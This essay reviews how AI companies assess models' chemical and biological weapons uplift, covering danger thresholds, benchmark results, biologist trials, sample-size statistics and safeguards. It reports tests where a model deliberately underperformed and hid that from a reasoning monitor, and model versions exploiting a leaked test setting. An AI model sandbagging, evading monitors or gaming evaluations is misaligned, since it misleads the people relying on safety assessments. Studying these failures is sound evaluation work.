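OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses two danger levels for biological and chemical weapons. A model is "High" if it can meaningfully help novices create a known severe threat. It is "Critical" if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can complete the whole engineering process without human intervention. OpenAI treats Astra as High but not Critical. Under the 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, the policy behind these levels, harm is severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars.

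Anthropic's lower level, CB-1, covers models that significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make and use weapons capable of catastrophic damage. In April 2026 Anthropic defined the higher level, CB-2, as significant help towards damage "far beyond those of past catastrophes such as COVID-19". By September it had changed the definition to cover models that can replace the scarce experts a well-resourced team would need to develop a new weapon with catastrophic potential. Anthropic also removed the comparison with COVID-19, so CB-2 now depends more on expertise than on the number of deaths.

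Google DeepMind's 2025 framework refers more directly to harm, as its first level for these weapons concerns added expected harm at a severe scale. But expected harm combines frequent small attacks and rare enormous ones in a single figure. OpenAI's definition puts an attack that kills 5,000 people in the same category as one that kills 5 million.

The companies also apply these levels as a precaution. Anthropic introduced stronger safeguards with Claude Opus 4 in 2025 because it could no longer rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training. It still finds it hard to tell whether Claude Mythos 5.1, its September 2026 model, reaches CB-1, but treats it as if it does. This is a sensible way to decide on safeguards, but it means a CB-1 or High rating does not measure uplift.

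### Tests of the model alone

OpenAI bases Astra's High rating mainly on four sets of laboratory questions. On three of them, the pass mark is roughly the score that an expert at the 80th percentile would get. On the fourth, which covers practical knowledge, it is the score that the experts' most common answers would get.

| Questions | Pass mark | Astra | Astra, with refusals counted as correct |
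|---|---|---|---|
| Virology problems, some with images | 31% | 56% | 63% |
| Errors in published procedures | 54% | 41% | 45% |
| Practical knowledge and troubleshooting | 80% | 63% | 90% |
| Errors in unpublished procedures | 36% | 48% | 63% |

OpenAI counts refusals as correct because it trains the model to refuse some of these questions, and refusing lowers the score without making the model less capable. On the 60 practical-knowledge questions, Astra got 38 right and declined to fully answer about 16. It got 86% of the rest right, so it would probably have passed if it had answered every question, unless the ones it refused were much harder.

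Experts had less trouble with errors in published procedures than in unpublished ones, while Astra did better on the unpublished ones. Models and people therefore find different things difficult, so it is hard to infer from a few scores where a user would get stuck. OpenAI says further laboratory trials could change its conclusion. It may also retire two of the four tests because it suspects they are becoming too easy for their scores to distinguish better models from worse ones.

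For the Critical level, OpenAI asked Astra to predict the results of unpublished experiments on proteins and viruses. Astra fell short of the pass mark on all four tests, scoring 0.53 and 0.40 on two that required 0.60. OpenAI set three of the pass marks partly from a survey of 14 outside experts and calls them preliminary. They are informed opinions about where the danger begins, since nobody has data linking these scores to attacks.

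A score could also be too low because the model deliberately underperformed. When OpenAI told Astra to underperform on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 85% to 69%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate errors, compared with nearly all of those made by the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI concludes that it probably couldn't reliably detect a model that was underperforming on purpose, though these results don't show that Astra did so on the biology tests.

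### Plans written by biologists

Anthropic also runs trials with people. In its April 2026 trial, PhD-level biologists with no background in weapons had 16 hours to write a complete procedure for making a virus from synthetic DNA. Six had only the internet, ten had Claude Opus 4.6, and twelve had the newer Claude Mythos Preview with its safeguards removed. Graders checked each procedure for 18 critical errors, any one of which would make it fail.

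The biologists with Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical errors, compared with 6.6 for those with Opus 4.6. They also wrote significantly better procedures than the internet-only group, with average scores reportedly at 0.64 of the maximum, compared with 0.37. Yet even the best procedure had two critical errors. Anthropic had decided to consider the result notable only if the average fell below 1.8 errors.

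When Mythos Preview did the task by itself, it averaged 4.0 errors over five runs, so the biologists seem to have added little. In an earlier trial, ten people with the older Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 errors, fewer than the group with Opus 4.6. The conditions differed slightly, but chance can also easily put two models in the wrong order when groups are this small.

In a separate trial, ten biologists tried to write a detailed plan for a catastrophic biological attack using Mythos Preview. Anthropic would have considered it notable if even one person had produced a credible plan with substantial help from the model, but nobody did. Looking for a single success suits the problem better than averaging the results, because one capable attacker can cause a catastrophe. But ten people are too few to reliably include someone with a rare ability. If 5% of such biologists could write a credible plan,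 a group of ten would have a 60% chance of including none of them.

Anthropic also asks specialists in virology and in chemical and biological defence to develop attack scenarios with the model and rate its help from 0 to 4. The biologists gave Mythos 5.1 a median rating of 2, which means the model saved an expert meaningful time. Two chemists rated it about as useful as a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0. As of April, Anthropic would take a rating of 4 from at least a third of the experts as a sign that a model might be CB-2. No expert has yet given any of its models a 4.

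*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, accepts that the model probably does not reach CB-2. But it criticises Anthropic for relying on the subjective ratings of perhaps fewer than ten experts, and for not reporting any outside check of its evidence on chemical and biological risk.

The successor, Mythos 5.2, came out in November. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's results from exercises in which teams had 16 hours to write a research report. In an exercise about viruses that infect bacteria, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished in time without the model. But no report has yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 probably doesn't reach CB-2, but objects that Anthropic hasn't made clear what higher score would have changed its decision. He also doubts that this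 method would give advance warning of a sudden jump in capability.

### The share of people who succeed

An average can hide a large change in the number of dangerous people. Suppose the 18 critical errors in the April trial are independent and equally likely. If procedures contain an average of 6.6 of these errors, 0.03% of procedures contain none. If the average falls by about a third, to 4.3, the share with none rises 27-fold, to 0.7%.

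Under the same assumptions, an average of three errors would still miss Anthropic's pass mark, but nearly 4% of procedures would have no critical errors. That would be more than 5,000 of the 150,000 biologists in Righetti's model. A successful attacker would come from this group, although Anthropic emphasises that a sound procedure is far from a finished virus.

The independence assumption could be wrong in either direction. Error-free procedures will be rarer than it implies if everyone makes errors at the same few steps, and more common if a few talented people avoid most errors. Companies could help settle this by publishing the number of errors in each procedure as well as the average.

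Measuring success directly takes many participants. For two groups of equal size, a standard formula gives the number needed in each:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the success rates without and with AI. The constants give a two-sided test at the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the difference. In the 2025 laboratory trial, 6.6% of the internet group completed the core tasks. To detect a rise of ten percentage points, to 16.6%, a trial needs about 157 people per group. With about 77, as in that trial, it has an even chance of missing the rise. (The one-sided test that the researchers used lowers the chance of missing it to a little under 40%.)

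The numbers grow quickly for smaller or rarer effects.

| Success without AI | Success with AI | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 6.6% | 16.6% | 157 |
| 6.6% | 7.6% | about 10,000 |
| 0.1% | 1% | about 1,100 |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | about 23,500 |

A trial of the last case would need about 300 times as many people as the 2025 trial. Even if none of 77 people succeeded, the true success rate could be as high as 3.8% (the 95% upper limit), which would be 760,000 people among 20 million science graduates.

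Researchers therefore have to estimate rare success indirectly, by measuring easier parts of the task and combining the results in a model. The estimate then depends as much on the model's assumptions as on the trial, as the calculation with 18 errors shows.

### Time, persistence and the whole chain

Time saved is easier to measure than rare success, and it affects how many people finish. Graders estimated that the work in the Mythos 5.2 reports would have taken 15 working days without the model, and that the work done with Opus 5.5 would have taken 8.4. Participants had the equivalent of two working days, so if the graders were right, Mythos 5.2 made them about 7.5 times as fast.

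In Righetti's estimates, the number of people still trying halves each time the duration doubles, so cutting a whole project to a quarter of its length would leave four times as many people working at the end. But these reports cover only research and planning. If planning takes a fifth of the total time, making it 7.5 times as fast shortens the project by 17%, and about 20% more people would last until the end. Trials need to record the time spent on each stage, including the practical work, and let people quit without losing money so that researchers can see whether AI keeps them going.

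The tests also need to follow the same people through every stage. If separate groups do the planning and the laboratory work, researchers can't tell whether the people who plan well are also good in the laboratory. When too few people reach a late stage, researchers could give some participants a correct result from the previous stage so they can continue. That would show which stage remains the main obstacle once AI has made the others easier.

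The results don't measure severity because the companies set it in advance. In April, Anthropic told its biology experts to explore events much worse than COVID-19, and its chemistry experts to explore events with more than 3,000 casualties. It then asked how feasible the plans were. Graders could also estimate each plan's chance of killing at least 1,000, 100,000 or 10 million people if the attackers carried it out. The estimates would be rough, but they would show whether AI makes existing plans more reliable or leads people to deadlier ones. A company could publish the overall probabilities without describing any plan.

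Small gains also add up over the years that people can use a model. Righetti assumes 0.03 serious attempts per million science graduates a year, so 20 million graduates would make about six attempts in a decade. If AI raised each attempt's chance of laboratory success by one percentage point, the chance of at least one extra success in that decade would be 6%. A trial would need about 10,000 people per group to detect a one-point gain. Most laboratory successes would not lead to an epidemic, but a company couldn't dismiss the gain just because its trial found no significant effect.

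### Novices or experts

Researchers disagree about whose uplift matters most. The case for testing novices is that there are so many of them. In Righetti's model, a biologist with a doctorate is ten times as likely as a science graduate to make a serious attempt, but graduates as a group would still make 13 times as many attempts. The biologists also have better chances of getting materials and avoiding detection. Even with these advantages included, raising the graduates' laboratory success by one percentage point adds as many attacks as raising the biologists' by five.

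The case for testing experts is that they are closer to success and can make better use of AI, because they know what to ask and can recognise a bad answer. In Anthropic's September tests, users who knew how to challenge the model caught more of its errors, while others carried the errors forward. Experts will therefore probably benefit before novices do, and a company that waits until novices succeed may learn too late that its model helps experts. Aum Shinrikyo also had scientists among its members, and the main suspect in the anthrax letters had scientific training.

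Experts might also cause deadlier attacks. One of Righetti's reviewers expected their attacks to do at least 100 times as much harm as the graduates' attacks. If the figure were 100, one extra percentage point of success among the biologists would add as many deaths as about 19 points among the graduates. The dispute therefore depends largely on severity, which the companies don't measure.

Some evidence suggests that AI narrows the gap between specialists and non-specialists. In September, Anthropic asked five teams to plan a defence against a hypothetical engineered crop disease. Each team paired a biologist with an experienced AI user. Two of the biologists were plant disease specialists and three were generalists. The specialists scored slightly higher, but the graders couldn't reliably tell which reports were theirs, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every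 measure. All of the biologists had doctorates, so the test provides little evidence about real beginners.

Expert trials are the better early warning, while novice trials are more useful for estimating how many attacks AI could add. The companies' tests leave a gap between novices and experts. Anthropic defines CB-1 by what people with basic technical training can do, but the April trial of known viruses used PhD-level biologists. If the biologists fail even with AI, less trained people probably will too, but their success wouldn't show how many science graduates could do the same.

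Experts are harder to compare because their skills differ so much. Researchers could have each expert do two similar tasks in random order, one with AI and one without. This compares each expert with themselves, so a trial needs fewer participants. This design works best for common outcomes such as time and errors, and can't detect one-in-a-thousand successes.

### Conventional attacks

OpenAI's High and Critical levels and Anthropic's CB-1 and CB-2 don't cover attacks with guns or ordinary bombs. OpenAI does test whether Astra responds safely to people planning violence, and reports that Astra does better than its predecessor. But these tests measure how often the model gives unsafe help, not how much that help would improve an attack.

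Uplift would be easier to detect for these attacks because they already succeed more often. About a quarter of terrorist attacks in Europe kill someone, and a trial would need only 55 people per group to detect a rise from 25% to 50%. Such a trial couldn't ethically involve real attacks, so researchers would have to compare written plans and have graders judge which ones would have worked. The graders could at least check their judgement by first grading disguised accounts of past attacks whose death tolls are known.

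### Safeguards on and off

Anthropic offers its latest model in two forms. Everyone can use Fable, which has strong biology safeguards, while approved organisations can apply for Mythos, which has fewer restrictions (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Testing without safeguards shows what the model could do for someone who gets around them or steals the model, while testing with them is closer to what an ordinary user would experience.

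Removing safeguards doesn't always reveal a model's full ability. Anthropic suspects that some weaknesses its experts found, such as overoptimistic plans, were worse in the unrestricted version they used. That version also predated the released model. The company is therefore somewhat less confident in its conclusions.

Tests with safeguards have to account for repeated attempts. If a user has a 1% chance of getting around the safeguards on each try, 100 independent tries give a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI measures something similar by letting an automated attacker adapt its questions to Astra's answers and counting the model as safe only if it resists every attempt. To estimate the risk from the worst attacks, companies would also need to know which users get past the safeguards. If those users are also the most capable attackers, blocking 90% of users would remove much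 less than 90% of the risk.

A test of working filters will overestimate protection if the filters are sometimes off. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an eleven-month lapse that Anthropic disclosed in August 2026. The lapse isn't evidence that anyone misused the model, and contractors are not a random sample of the public.

Evidence from real misuse lags behind the newest models. Of the misuse cases Anthropic reported in September 2026, only one involved a Fable or Mythos model, and that was a case of illicit distillation, in which someone trains another model on Claude's answers. The other cases involved less capable models, so they show little about what attackers could do with the most capable ones.

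### Cost and delay

Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 about two months after publishing its tests of Mythos 5.1. A laboratory trial as long as the one in 2025 would barely finish in that time, even if it began on release day. Anthropic says it may skip uplift trials for models that don't advance the frontier, because the results are unlikely to change its risk assessment. Skipping trials saves time but leaves gaps in the record if each model is only slightly better than the last.

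*Review of the CB risk determination* recommends developing new automated tests, because expert grading is slow and may become impractical as progress accelerates. The reviewers also suspect that one of Anthropic's automated tests, a task on designing genetic sequences, underestimates Mythos 5.1. Anthropic gave the model two hours and a million tokens, or units of text. The reviewers estimate that the human participants had resources that cost 2 to 10 times as much, so the model might have scored better with more computing time.

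Automated tests are fast, but they can have flaws that go unnoticed. OpenAI retired one partly because the name of a setting in the test revealed how many answers were correct, and some versions of the model used that information. Automated tests also leave out the user, so companies still need periodic trials with people, as Righetti proposed.

Companies could learn more from these trials if they shared a task and a grading scheme. Thirteen groups the size of Anthropic's April group with Mythos Preview would total 156 people, almost enough to detect the ten-point rise. The companies would also need as many people working without AI, and the combined result would be an average over several models rather than a measure of the newest one. It would still come too late for most release decisions, but it could show whether the faster tests predict actual uplift.
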